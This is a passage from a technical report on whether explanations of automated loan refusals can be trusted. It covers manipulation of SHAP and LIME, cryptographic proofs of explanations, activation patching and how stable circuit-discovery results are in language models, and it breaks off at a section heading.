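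None of the eight versions had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The estimated effects on the odds of a correct decision ranged from a 24% decrease to a 19% increase, and the study can't rule out a modest benefit or harm. Some versions clearly raised confidence. Conditional Shapley values raised the odds of reporting a higher level of confidence by 58% compared with no explanation, and two other versions raised them by about 50%, while some had little effect.

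Filling in absent features with zeros gave the best result on the deletion test, but participants were most likely to call the resulting explanations confusing. Across cases, neither deletion scores nor conciseness predicted greater clarity or confidence.

High confidence was not a sign of a correct explanation either. To produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to imitate each version of SHAP. For the two versions that raised confidence most, the networks' top feature matched that of a much slower calculation only 63% and 53% of the time, compared with at least 80% for most of the others.

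Most of the participants were not professionals, and they were assessing risk, not checking whether explanations were faithful. Still, the study gives a judge or applicant reason to be cautious about a filed explanation that seems convincing. The participants could see the case data and compare an applicant with others, whereas a later reader may have only the list of reasons.

### Testing the explanation in the file

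Testing the explanation of the refusal itself and filing the result would be more useful than noting that the bank used a "validated" method, since the validation was done on other cases, perhaps with another model. If an application has 16 features, there are only 560 sets of three. The bank can replace each set with the values of a stated comparison applicant, run the model, and rank the sets by how much the estimated risk falls. If the three filed reasons rank first, the file can truthfully state that replacing any other three features with those values would not have lowered the estimated risk more.

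The bank should also run the reverse test, keeping each set of three and replacing everything else, to catch cases where either of two problems was enough by itself. Together the tests take 1,120 runs of the model, fewer than the feature combinations KernelSHAP tries by default for one explanation of this size. The results would still depend on the comparison applicant, and some of the altered applications might be unrealistic. But readers could see from the file what the bank had tested, and could repeat every run if they had the stored model.

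## Explanations shaped by the party that produces them

A bank that tests its own explanations still chooses the tests, the comparison applicant and the model, and it has reasons to prefer some results. If the model relied on something embarrassing, the bank benefits from a file that lists something else. It could produce that file dishonestly, by building a model whose explanations mislead, or within the rules, by picking the most convenient of several defensible explanations.

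### Why accurate predictions don't settle the explanation

A bank validates a model by comparing its predictions with what happened to real borrowers. Attributions also depend on the model's outputs for unusual applications and on how sharply its output changes as the inputs change, and validation does little to constrain either.

The loan model D × H can be explained against a baseline of four past applicants, (2, 3), (1, 3), (1, 0) and (1, 0). None of them has two months' debts and no searches, but marginal Shapley values use the model's output for that combination, which is 0. A second model could output 2 there and match D × H everywhere else. Both models would give the four applicants the same scores, and both would accept someone with the missing combination. But for the refused applicant with D = 2 and H = 3, the first model's attributions are 1.5 for debts and 2.25 for searches, while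 the second model's are 2 and 1.75. The top reason changes from searches to debts only because the models differ on a combination that none of the four applicants has.

Slopes have the same problem. Suppose the two measures of income in the example, u from the form and v from bank statements, always match. Predictions are then accurate as long as the slopes for u and v add up to 2.1. Slopes of 2 and 0.1 fit the data perfectly, and so do −5 and 7.1. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, point out that whoever controls a model can therefore change how it behaves away from real data without changing its decisions about real people.

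Between 2018 and 2020, researchers showed that this weakness can be exploited. In their survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) credit the first attack to Ghorbani and colleagues, who found that a tiny change to a photograph could transform the explanation of a neural network's answer without changing the answer. Heo, Dimanov and their colleagues found that developers could adjust a network so that its explanations concealed what it relied on. Slack and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP could both produce harmless-looking explanations for a discriminatory model. Making an unfair model look fair in this way is called fairwashing.

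One defence, proposed in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020), is to keep only the part of the slope that runs in directions in which real cases vary. For u and v, this gives 1.05 to each whatever the original split, so nobody can manipulate the result by changing it. But like averaging over several models, it hides that model 1 relies almost entirely on the form. The method also takes a lot of work for complex data such as photographs, because someone first has to estimate those directions.

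More recent work looks promising against known attacks. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) presents an explanation method that, on credit and criminal-justice models, resisted an attack designed to hide a sensitive feature. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes a quality measure that always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. Both papers used copies of published attacks, so neither result guarantees protection against new ones. Baniecki and Biecek found types of attack that no defence clearly addressed, including some that tamper with the data.

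### Choosing among acceptable explanations

A bank can shape its explanation without an attack by choosing from several correct ones. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes how a provider could switch methods, change a method's settings, or rerun a random method until it likes the result. Alice's five SHAP runs, for example, produced five different top threes. The bank could file any of them, and each would be a genuine output of standard software.

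Hiding discrimination is the best-known motive for shaping explanations, but Goethals and colleagues describe others. A company could give easy advice, such as asking for a slightly smaller loan, to applicants it wants, and give the rest advice they can't follow. A recruiter could tell a rejected candidate that knowing the programming language Python would have helped, and show an advertisement for a Python course next to the explanation.

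Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) study this kind of selection in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. In one of their examples, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman who has a temporary job and an income of €25,000. She would have got the loan if she had been a man earning €28,000, or if she had been 31, with a permanent job and an income of €26,000. If the lender's rule is to report the explanation with the fewest changes, it must report the one that mentions sex, which needs two changes instead of three. But under a common measure of distance, the other explanation is slightly closer to her application (1.025 against 1.044). A lender that looks at both and then announces that it uses distance can report the explanation that doesn't mention sex and show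 an auditor that it followed its stated rule.

Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it isn't the top choice under a rule fixed independently of the results. They found that such explanations were hard to detect even with full access to the procedure. Valid explanations already varied so much that cherry-picking made little difference to the usual measures of quality. So even if an auditor reproduces the filed explanation exactly, the lender may have discarded a more revealing one.

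A bank can also choose the model. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) used automatic model-building software on 23 datasets and checked how often a standard random forest's most important feature fell out of the top three in more accurate models. For about a third of the datasets, they found no such case in the time available. For a similar share, the feature dropped out in almost every more accurate model. Datasets whose features contained overlapping information were more vulnerable, as the example of u and v suggests.

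These results show that on some datasets a bank could remove an awkward feature from its explanations and improve its model's accuracy at the same time. Sharma and colleagues compare this with p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and publish only the ones that give a significant result. As with p-hacking, an analyst may do it without intending to deceive anyone, by adjusting the model until the explanation looks sensible. The results are about a feature's average importance, so they don't show how easily a bank could change the reasons for one refusal.

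### The case against explanations from an interested party

Bordt and colleagues argue that this freedom makes explanations produced after a decision unsuitable whenever the people giving and receiving them have opposed interests. Developers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation, but a bank that expects an applicant to use the explanation against it wants one that is hard to contest.

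The bank controls the method, its settings, the model and the reference data. Bordt and colleagues show that each can affect the explanation. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for those predictions. In an artificial example with two groups of people, changing the reference data from one group to both moved almost all the credit from one feature to another. On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell from those of a model trained on random labels.

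They also argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for its output, so an applicant can't prove that the bank's plausible explanation is wrong. In their view, an independent examiner wouldn't solve the problem either. The examiner would have to be able to run the model to check an explanation, and anyone who can do that would do better to ignore the explanation and test the model directly, for example by comparing its decisions for men and women.

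Theory supports the claim that checking explanations requires access to the model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) asks whether applicants could detect false explanations by pooling the decisions and explanations they received. It treats an explanation as a simple rule that should hold for a region of similar applicants. Checking the rule requires other people in that region, so the number of cases needed grows roughly as 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. In one constructed example with d features, a linear rule must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover at most 3^(1−d) of the population. With 20 features, that maximum is less than one person in a billion.

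They conclude that groups of applicants can't audit explanations of complex models, and that an auditor needs more access. The theorem doesn't cover Shapley values, which don't state a rule for any particular region. On small tabular datasets, some methods also produce regions large enough to check.

The claim that an independent examiner has no use for explanations is weaker. It is right for an examiner who wants to know whether a model discriminates, but a court reviewing one refusal also wants to know whether the bank told the truth about it. If the bank files a score and states the method and baseline, an examiner can check the score by recomputing it on the stored model, even if other baselines are equally legitimate. A different result reveals an error or a lie that tests of the model alone would have missed. The examiner can also try other baselines to see whether the bank's choice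 changed the top reason, although this wouldn't reveal why the bank chose that baseline.

*XAudit* (2022) found that honest explanations reduced the average number of questions an auditor had to put to a model, but did not settle what happens when the explanations are wrong. Bordt and colleagues' argument therefore succeeds against a file that only the bank can check, and much less against one that someone else can recompute.

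### Fixing the choices in advance

The easiest defence is for the bank to fix its method and settings before it makes any decisions, as medical researchers do when they register a trial's analysis plan before seeing the data. Hinns and colleagues recommend this kind of constraint over trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards. The plan has to cover every choice that could change the list, including the baseline, the grouping of features, the software version, the random seed and the rule for breaking ties. The bank should give a dated copy to someone else, since it could otherwise rewrite the plan later.

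This stops the bank from choosing separately for each applicant, but the bank can still test several plans on old applications and adopt the one whose explanations mention awkward features least often. Goethals and colleagues therefore want governments to agree on which methods to use and independent auditors to check that companies comply. They see disclosure of the method and settings as a short-term measure that removes only some of the opportunities for manipulation.

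The bank can also use a cryptographic commitment to prove later that it hasn't swapped the model. Software combines the model's parameters with a random number to produce a short code, which the bank publishes. The code reveals nothing about the model, but finding a different model that matches it is computationally infeasible. If the bank produces a model in 2029, an examiner can check that it is the one the bank committed to in 2026. But the commitment doesn't show that this model made the decision, and it can't be used to recompute anything if the bank has deleted the model.

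### Proving that the bank ran the calculation

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) use such proofs to let an applicant check a LIME explanation without seeing the bank's model.

The bank first publishes commitments to its model and to a secret random number. The applicant then submits an application together with another random number. The two numbers determine the altered copies of the application that LIME uses, so the bank can't rerun LIME until it gets a convenient list of features. The bank returns the decision, the highest-ranked features and a proof. The proof covers the model's output for the application and for every altered copy, and the linear formula that LIME fits to those outputs.

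Finding the best formula inside the proof would be slow, so the bank only proves that its formula is close to the best one:

l(w) − l(w*) ≤ l(w) − g ≤ ε

Here l(w) is the error of the bank's formula (including LIME's penalty for complexity), l(w*) is the lowest possible error, and ε is the permitted gap. The bank supplies g, a lower bound on l(w*). Checking that l(w) and g are close is much easier than searching for w*.

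Yadav and colleagues tested this on three credit and income datasets, using 300 altered copies per explanation. They also tested BorderLIME, a variant that first looks for a nearby case with the opposite decision and explains the model there.

| Model | Method | Time to produce proof | Time to check it | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
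| Neural network | BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest | LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest | BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.25 KB |

A bank could easily store a proof of this size with every refusal. But the neural networks had only two layers of 16 units, and the forests had five or six trees. Larger models would presumably take longer. The system also had to round the neural networks' parameters to four decimal places, which lowered their accuracy by about 1%.

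### What the proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that the committed model gives this output for this application, and that running LIME on that model with the stated settings gives this list of features within a stated tolerance. This rules out inventing the list or using one model for the decision and another for the explanation.

The proof doesn't establish that the list is faithful. LIME did poorly at identifying planted trigger words in the tests by Lee and colleagues, and a proof would have certified its wrong answers along with its right ones. Similarly, in the example of the missing applicant, a proof for Shapley values would certify debts as the top reason for one model and searches for the other, and both certificates would be valid. The proof also doesn't show that the bank chose its settings fairly.

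Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank could also train a model to make biased decisions with innocent-looking explanations, and then prove those explanations correct. They suggest adding a proof of how the bank trained the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides one for XGBoost, showing that a committed model was trained on committed data with the stated algorithm. Such a proof would expose a bank that altered the model after training, but not one that trained fifty models properly and committed to the one with the most convenient explanations.

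A provider may also forge its training data. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) examined nine schemes for certifying properties such as accuracy and fairness, and found six at least partly vulnerable to such forgery. In one case, a model passed an audit with over 99% accuracy but was less than 30% accurate on new data of the same kind. The cryptography worked as intended, but it certified only how the model behaved on the audit data. The researchers recommend auditing with data that is independent of both the model and its training data.

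Other recent proofs cover attribution to training examples instead of input features. *ZK-Value* (2026) certifies such scores on committed data. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) gives someone with little computing power a way to check scores from an untrusted party. The number of times the checker must retrain the model grows as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, and does not depend on the size of the dataset. Karchmer and colleagues expect the mathematics to apply to other attribution tasks.

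Cryptographic proofs are most useful when the bank won't show its model to anyone. If a regulator or another independent party can have a copy of the model, it can rerun the filed calculation without a proof. It can also try a baseline that the bank didn't choose, or correct a disputed figure in the application and see whether the bank would still have refused the loan.

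## Interventions inside the model and what they prove about one decision

Someone with a copy of the bank's model can also examine how it gets from the application to the estimated risk. Attributions can't establish this, because very different mechanisms can respond to changed inputs in the same way. If the model is a neural network, an analyst can use activation patching, which replaces an internal value with its value from another run and measures the change in output.

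### Swapping one internal value

A neural network calculates its output in layers, each working from the numbers that earlier layers produced. Suppose the bank's model is a network, and an analyst wants to know whether one internal component, M, affected the 31% estimate that led to the refusal. There are four steps:

1. Run the model on the original application. The output is 31%.
2. Run it on a contrast application, which is the same except that the card balances are low. The output is 16%. Save the value that M takes.
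3. Run the original application again, but overwrite M's value with the saved one and let the later layers work from it. The output is 25%.
4. Subtract the first output from the third. The swap lowered the estimated risk by 6 percentage points.

Researchers call this the component's indirect effect, because it measures influence that passes from the input to the output through that component. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, give a formula that for a single decision amounts to

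S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x))

where e is the component, x is the original application and x′ is the contrast. Mₑ(x) is the value the component takes when the model runs on x, and Y(x, m) is the output when the model runs on x with the component held at m. The second term is therefore just the ordinary output, and the formula gives 25 − 31 = −6. Some papers subtract in the opposite order, so a file has to state which order it uses.

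A correlation would be weaker evidence. M's value might rise and fall with the estimated risk across thousands of applicants because both depend on card balances, even if no later layer used M. In the patched run, the application and the model stay the same, so only the swap can have changed the output. *Representation in large language models* (2025) compares this to a time machine, since a researcher can rerun the same input as often as necessary and change one thing each time.

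The result still depends on which input is used for contrast. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in values from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that deal with the landmark, while patching in values from an Italian version of the prompt finds those that track the language. If the bank's contrast changes only the card balances, making them low, a component that responds only to the length of the credit history takes the same value in both runs. Its score is therefore zero, even if the short history added several points to the estimate.

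### When either of two components is enough

Suppose component A switches on when an applicant's card balances are close to their limit, and component B switches on when the applicant has recently applied for credit several times. The model outputs 1, a refusal, if either is on. Both are on for this applicant and off for the contrast application.

| Run | A | B | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
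| Original | on | on | 1 | |
| Original, A switched off | off | on | 1 | 0 |
| Original, B switched off | on | off | 1 | 0 |
| Contrast | off | off | 0 | |
| Contrast, A restored | on | off | 1 | 1 |
| Contrast, B restored | off | on | 1 | 1 |

Switching off either A or B alone changes nothing because the other is still on. But restoring either one to the contrast run brings back the refusal. A therefore scores 0 in the first test and 1 in the second, even though the model, the applicant and the contrast are the same.

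Heimersheim and Nanda explain that switching a component off tests whether it was necessary for the output, while restoring it tests whether it is sufficient to bring the output back. If the model refused only when components A and B were both on, switching off either one would remove the refusal. With both off, restoring only one would not bring the refusal back.

Most components fall between these extremes. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two directions differ by an interaction term:

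effect of switching off = effect of restoring + interaction

interaction = Y(x) − Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x′)) + Y(x′)

Y(x) and Y(x′) are the ordinary outputs, and the formula counts a fall in output from switching a component off as positive. For A, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which cancels the effect of restoring it. Suppose that putting M's original value into the contrast run raises the estimated risk from 16% to 18%. The interaction is then 31 − 18 − 25 + 16 = 4, because switching M off lowers the risk by 6 points but restoring it raises the risk by only 2. The extra 4 points come from M and the rest of the network acting together, and neither the 6 nor the 2 is M's "true" share.

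The interaction tends to be small when the two inputs are similar, and it disappears if the later layers only add the effects of M to those of everything else. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this on language models by ranking their attention heads, the components that move information between words. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the two directions gave almost identical rankings (a correlation of 0.996) when the contrast only changed a word from singular to plural. When the inputs were less similar, the correlation fell to about 0.51 on two other tasks, and a larger version of the model scored 0.10 on one of them. A bank should therefore use a contrast close to the real application and file the results for both directions.

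### Backup components and broken chains

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes cases like A and B as overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes that are each enough by themselves. In a standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. If either rock were removed, the other would still break the bottle, so tests that remove one component at a time lead to the odd conclusion that neither rock broke it.

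Preemption is a related problem, in which one cause acts and a backup would have acted in its absence. Networks contain such backups. Given the text "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave some milk to", GPT-2 small correctly continues with "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues identified attention heads that copy the correct name, and found that when they disabled these heads, others took over. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the later components made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, a component that contributes 10 points would seem to contribute only 3 when an analyst switches it off.

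Backups in a language model don't show that two components often produce the same output at full strength at once. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated this in a large language model, and that the effects of several components usually add up, so each one can still be detected. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families, and found that more than one set of neurons can be sufficient for an answer. This is closer to the case of A and B, though two sets that can each produce an answer may not contribute equally in an ordinary run.

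Mueller also points out that A can depend on B, and B on C, without A depending on C. For example, a rolling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the boulder doesn't save the hiker's life. Similarly, suppose high card balances add 3 points to a risk score directly, but also switch on a component that subtracts 3 points. The component depends on the balances, and the score depends on the component, since switching it off would add 3 points. But lowering the balances would leave the score unchanged. A bank could file two correct patching results, one for each link, and a reader might wrongly infer that high balances lowered the applicant's score.

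Testing only the final output has the opposite drawback, because it can miss steps. An earlier study of Pythia-70M, a small language model, found a component that helps continue numbered lists, but none that fed into it. Mueller measured effects on that component instead of on the final output, and found a chain of components leading to it. The first detected particular numbers, later ones detected lists of numbers, and the last detected increasing sequences.

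### What counts as an actual cause

Switching off one component applies the "but-for" test, which asks whether the outcome would have happened without the supposed cause. The test fails when components A and B are both active and either alone would produce the refusal, because switching off just one doesn't change the outcome. Philosophers have developed definitions of actual causation for such cases. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition, roughly, counts A as a cause if the outcome would depend on A with certain other facts held fixed, even at values they didn't actually have. With B held off, the refusal depends on A, so A is a cause, and so is B by the same reasoning. Halpern's 2015 revision allows other facts to be held only as they actually were, which makes A and B a joint cause instead.

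Holding other facts fixed also deals with backups. Suppose B is a backup that is off in the original run and comes on only when A goes off. If an analyst switches off A and keeps B off, as it actually was, the refusal disappears, which identifies A, not B, as the cause. According to *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), Sander Beckers's more recent definitions instead treat a cause as a necessary member of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. In the original example, A and B are each sufficient alone, so both count as causes.

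Little work seems to apply a full definition of this type to the internal components of a trained network. Mueller uses the philosophical literature to diagnose what patching misses, but recommends better counterfactual tests rather than a different theory. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* does build explanations on actual causation, and includes a loan example in which a failed check lies between the applicant's gender and the decision. The variables in that example have known meanings, which makes the problem much easier than in a network with thousands of unlabelled parts.

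The main obstacle is the number of combinations. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so an analyst could switch off or hold fixed 2¹⁴⁴ different sets of heads, far too many to test. *Representation in large language models* argues that overdetermination is everywhere in neural networks but poses no difficulty in principle, because researchers can rerun the model with suitable controls. This is right when they suspect a few particular components, but it doesn't help much when the backup is a component they don't suspect.

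### One applicant's result and the average

Once the analyst has fixed the model, component, application and contrast, the effect is a definite number that anyone with the model can recompute. Méloux and colleagues studied how much this number varies between inputs by measuring the exact effect of every connection between components in GPT-2 small on two language tasks. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect, even though all the prompts for a task were of the same kind.

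If M had an average effect of 6 points and a standard deviation of 3, its effect on many applicants would be under 3 points or over 9. Researchers usually want the average, because they combine such scores into a circuit meant to describe the model's behaviour in general. But the variation may reflect real differences in how much a component matters for each applicant, so the bank can't file M's average effect as the reason for a particular refusal.

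Measuring the effect of every connection exactly is slow. Méloux and colleagues count two runs of the model per connection per input, or about 65,000 runs for one prompt in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections. Researchers therefore often use edge attribution patching, which estimates each effect by multiplying the slope of the output by the difference between a component's two values. Like the gradient for input features, this estimate can miss a component whose effect has levelled off.

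With this approximation, the standard deviation across prompts often exceeded the average effect, which means that much of the variation came from the approximation rather than the model. The comparison covers only one small model, because exact scores for larger ones required too much computation. A bank that wants to explain one refusal has a much smaller task than a researcher with thousands of prompts. It could use the approximation to shortlist components and then measure those exactly.

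### The dispute over misleading directions

A single component may hold several kinds of information, so researchers sometimes patch only part of it. They choose a direction, which is a weighted combination of many internal values, and swap only the component's position along it. They often find the direction with distributed alignment search, which optimises for the swap that best produces the desired output.

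*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a swap can succeed through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Its simplest example is a network with three internal units that copies its input to h₁ and h₃ and keeps h₂ at zero. The output is 2h₂ + h₃, so h₁ doesn't affect it. An input of 1 gives internal values of (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5.

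Suppose we now run the network on 1 and patch the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally, using the run on 5. The patch raises the sum of h₁ and h₂ from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each. The internal values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the effect of changing the input to 5, which suggests that the network stores its input in this direction. But the patch works only by giving h₂ a value that it never has in an ordinary run.

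Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Patching an optimised direction in one layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect later layers, the reduction was only 13.5%. Replacing the whole layer strengthened the preference by 8%. They don't reject the method altogether, because they also found a direction elsewhere that passed these checks, with reductions of 140.7%, 127.5% and 123.6% in the corresponding tests.

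Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They see these results as showing how networks spread information over many units. They also apply the removal test to h₃, the unit that actually carries the input in the small example. After removal, the patch produces an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the original change remains. The genuine direction therefore scores worse than the misleading one, which keeps 40%. Rescaling the remaining part to full length, which they say the original code did, gives 100% for both, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this example.

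Makelov and colleagues had acknowledged that the labels in their small network are artificial, since describing the same units with rotated axes makes the misleading direction look genuine. They argue that in a real model, rotating the axes this way would have to mix separate components. The evidence from real models is also disputed. Wu and colleagues stress that the 46.7% patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, and that three with effects of this size would reverse it.

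The disagreement matters less if the claim is only that changing a direction can control the output. But a record of why an AI decided has to describe what the model did with the actual application. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often produce internal states outside the network's normal range. For example, if two internal values, plotted as a point, always lie within a circle of radius 1, combining one value from each of two runs can give a point 1.41 from the centre. They too argue that the harm depends on the claim. Such a state is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a pathway that real inputs never use.

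*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested how often patches succeed for the wrong reason by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so any success that relied on them was such a case. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distributed alignment search used the planted pathways in 81–100% of its successes, except when the pathways were designed to keep every unit within its normal range.

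The results for unmodified models were more reassuring. Liu and Chen checked whether successful patches relied on units outside their normal range. They found no such reliance in ordinary patches, which replaced a whole internal state at one point in the model. The main exception among optimised patches was a search that the researchers had barred from using the most obvious directions. In one model, about 30% of its successes on a grammar task looked suspicious. However, the check caught at most 2.6% of planted cases in which every unit stayed within its normal range, so it can't rule out hidden pathways of that kind. For a filed explanation, replacing a whole component is safer than searching for the direction with the most convincing effect.

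### The sentence a bank can file

For the component M, the bank is entitled to file this:

In model version 1, the estimated risk for the original application falls from 31% to 25% when only component M is changed, to the value it takes on the stored contrast application.

It should add that, in the reverse test, M's original value raises the contrast application's estimated risk from 16% to 18%. Both statements remain true after the bank replaces the model, and anyone with the old version can check them.

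The bank can't shorten this to "M caused the refusal", because the estimate is still above the 20% limit with the swapped value, so the bank would still have refused the loan. It also can't call M "the mechanism" behind the score. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against this because other pathways may be equally sufficient, and a claim that a component was necessary for one output requires a separate test that specifies what stays fixed. The result also doesn't show that M represents card balances, since M may respond to many other things that the contrast left unchanged.

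If switching off A has no effect, the bank can write that this change alone left the refusal in place, but not that A played no part. If it suspects that B also contributed, it can switch off both and report that the refusal disappears.

Even a correct entry about M may not help the applicant much, because the applicant can't dispute or correct an internal component. The contrast run already shows that low card balances would have lowered the estimated risk to 16%, below the limit, and it requires no access to the model's internal values. Patching is more useful to an examiner who wants to know how the balances affected the estimate, or whether the model used the same components to give two applicants the same score.

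## Circuits and whether a second analyst would find the same one

Patching M showed how one component affected one risk estimate. An examiner may also want to know how the whole network turns applications into estimates. To find out, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of the network's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. A bank that files a circuit as a description of its model needs some assurance that another competent analyst would find roughly the same circuit in that model.

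### From single effects to a circuit

Most methods take three steps, which Méloux and colleagues treat as a problem in statistics. The analyst measures or estimates the effect of every connection on many inputs, averages those effects, and keeps the connections whose averages are large enough:

Ŝ(e) = (1/n) × Σ S(e, xᵢ, xᵢ′)

circuit = every connection e with |Ŝ(e)| ≥ t

Here S is the patching effect of connection e for one input and its contrast, n is the number of inputs, and t is a cut-off the analyst chooses.

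Suppose an analyst measures three connections in the bank's network on four applicants. The table shows how many percentage points each swap takes off the estimated risk.

| Connection | Applicant 1 | Applicant 2 | Applicant 3 | Applicant 4 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Q | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| R | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the analyst keeps the two connections with the highest means, the circuit is P and Q. A second analyst who uses medians gets P and R, as does a third who uses means but whose sample leaves out applicant 1. Researchers usually compare two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. The circuits P and Q and P and R share one connection out of three, an overlap of 0.33.

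For applicant 1, Q mattered twice as much as any other connection, but the circuit includes only P and R. Like M's average effect, a circuit can be a fair summary of many decisions and still give the wrong explanation for a particular refusal.

The analyst also has to choose the inputs, a contrast for each, a measure of the output, and whether to calculate effects exactly or approximate them. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn that measuring the output as a probability instead of a logit, the raw score used to calculate it, can change which components rank highest.

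Analysts also choose how to test the finished circuit. A strict test keeps only the chosen connections, while a looser one keeps everything the chosen components send out. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that the looser test raised the accuracy of one set of connections by 85 percentage points.

Some methods don't score connections separately. ACDC, a popular one, starts with the whole network and tries removing connections one by one, replacing what each carries with its value from the contrast run. It makes a removal permanent if

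KL(p_model ‖ p_remaining) < τ

where KL measures how far the output probabilities of the remaining circuit are from the full model's, and τ is another cut-off. The order of removal can affect the result. In the earlier example where component A or B alone is enough for a refusal, ACDC keeps only B if it tries to remove A first, and only A if it tries to remove B first. The two circuits have nothing in common, but each reproduces the refusal.

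### How much the circuits vary

Méloux and colleagues measured this variation on three language tasks: choosing the right name to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, choosing a verb that agrees with its noun, and predicting a year later than the one in the prompt. They drew 100 samples from the original prompts with replacement, so each sample repeated some prompts and left out others. They also tried paraphrases and new prompts of the same kind. The table gives the average overlap between pairs of circuits for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B, a newer and larger model from Meta.

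| Model and task | Resampled prompts | New prompts | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 small, verbs | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Llama-3.2-1B, names | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, verbs | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Llama-3.2-1B, years | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Resampling the old prompts changed the circuits more than writing new ones did. This is plausible because resampling a large set leaves out about 37% of the prompts on average, so the analyst has less data. Larger sets of prompts would presumably reduce this kind of variation.

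Some of these circuits were also poor descriptions of the model. On the verb task, Llama's circuits gave a different answer from the full model for about 80% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about how the model chooses verbs. The task with years is better evidence because its circuits differed from the model on only 21% of resampled prompts, yet their average overlap was 0.42.

Changing the settings had larger effects. Méloux and colleagues compared seven combinations of settings on the task with years, using a version of Llama trained to follow instructions. Six of the resulting circuits matched the model's answers about equally often. The researchers used the most typical circuit, with 28 connections, as a reference. A circuit with 16 connections had an overlap of 0.571 with it, which is 16/28, so the smaller circuit lay entirely inside the larger one. A circuit with 10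 connections had an overlap of 0.086 because it shared only three connections with the reference. A low overlap can therefore mean that one analyst cut more strictly or that the analysts found different connections, and a reader needs the circuit sizes to tell which.

Circuits found for the same task overlap more in the connections they exclude than in those they include. When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once for GPT-2 small, they obtained 330 circuits for the same task. Of the model's 32,491 connections, only 464 appeared in any circuit, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. A bank could record those seven with some confidence, but they would not be enough to explain how the model predicts a year.

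The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Of the five cases in the table, only GPT-2 small's verb circuits meet this standard.

### When several explanations are valid

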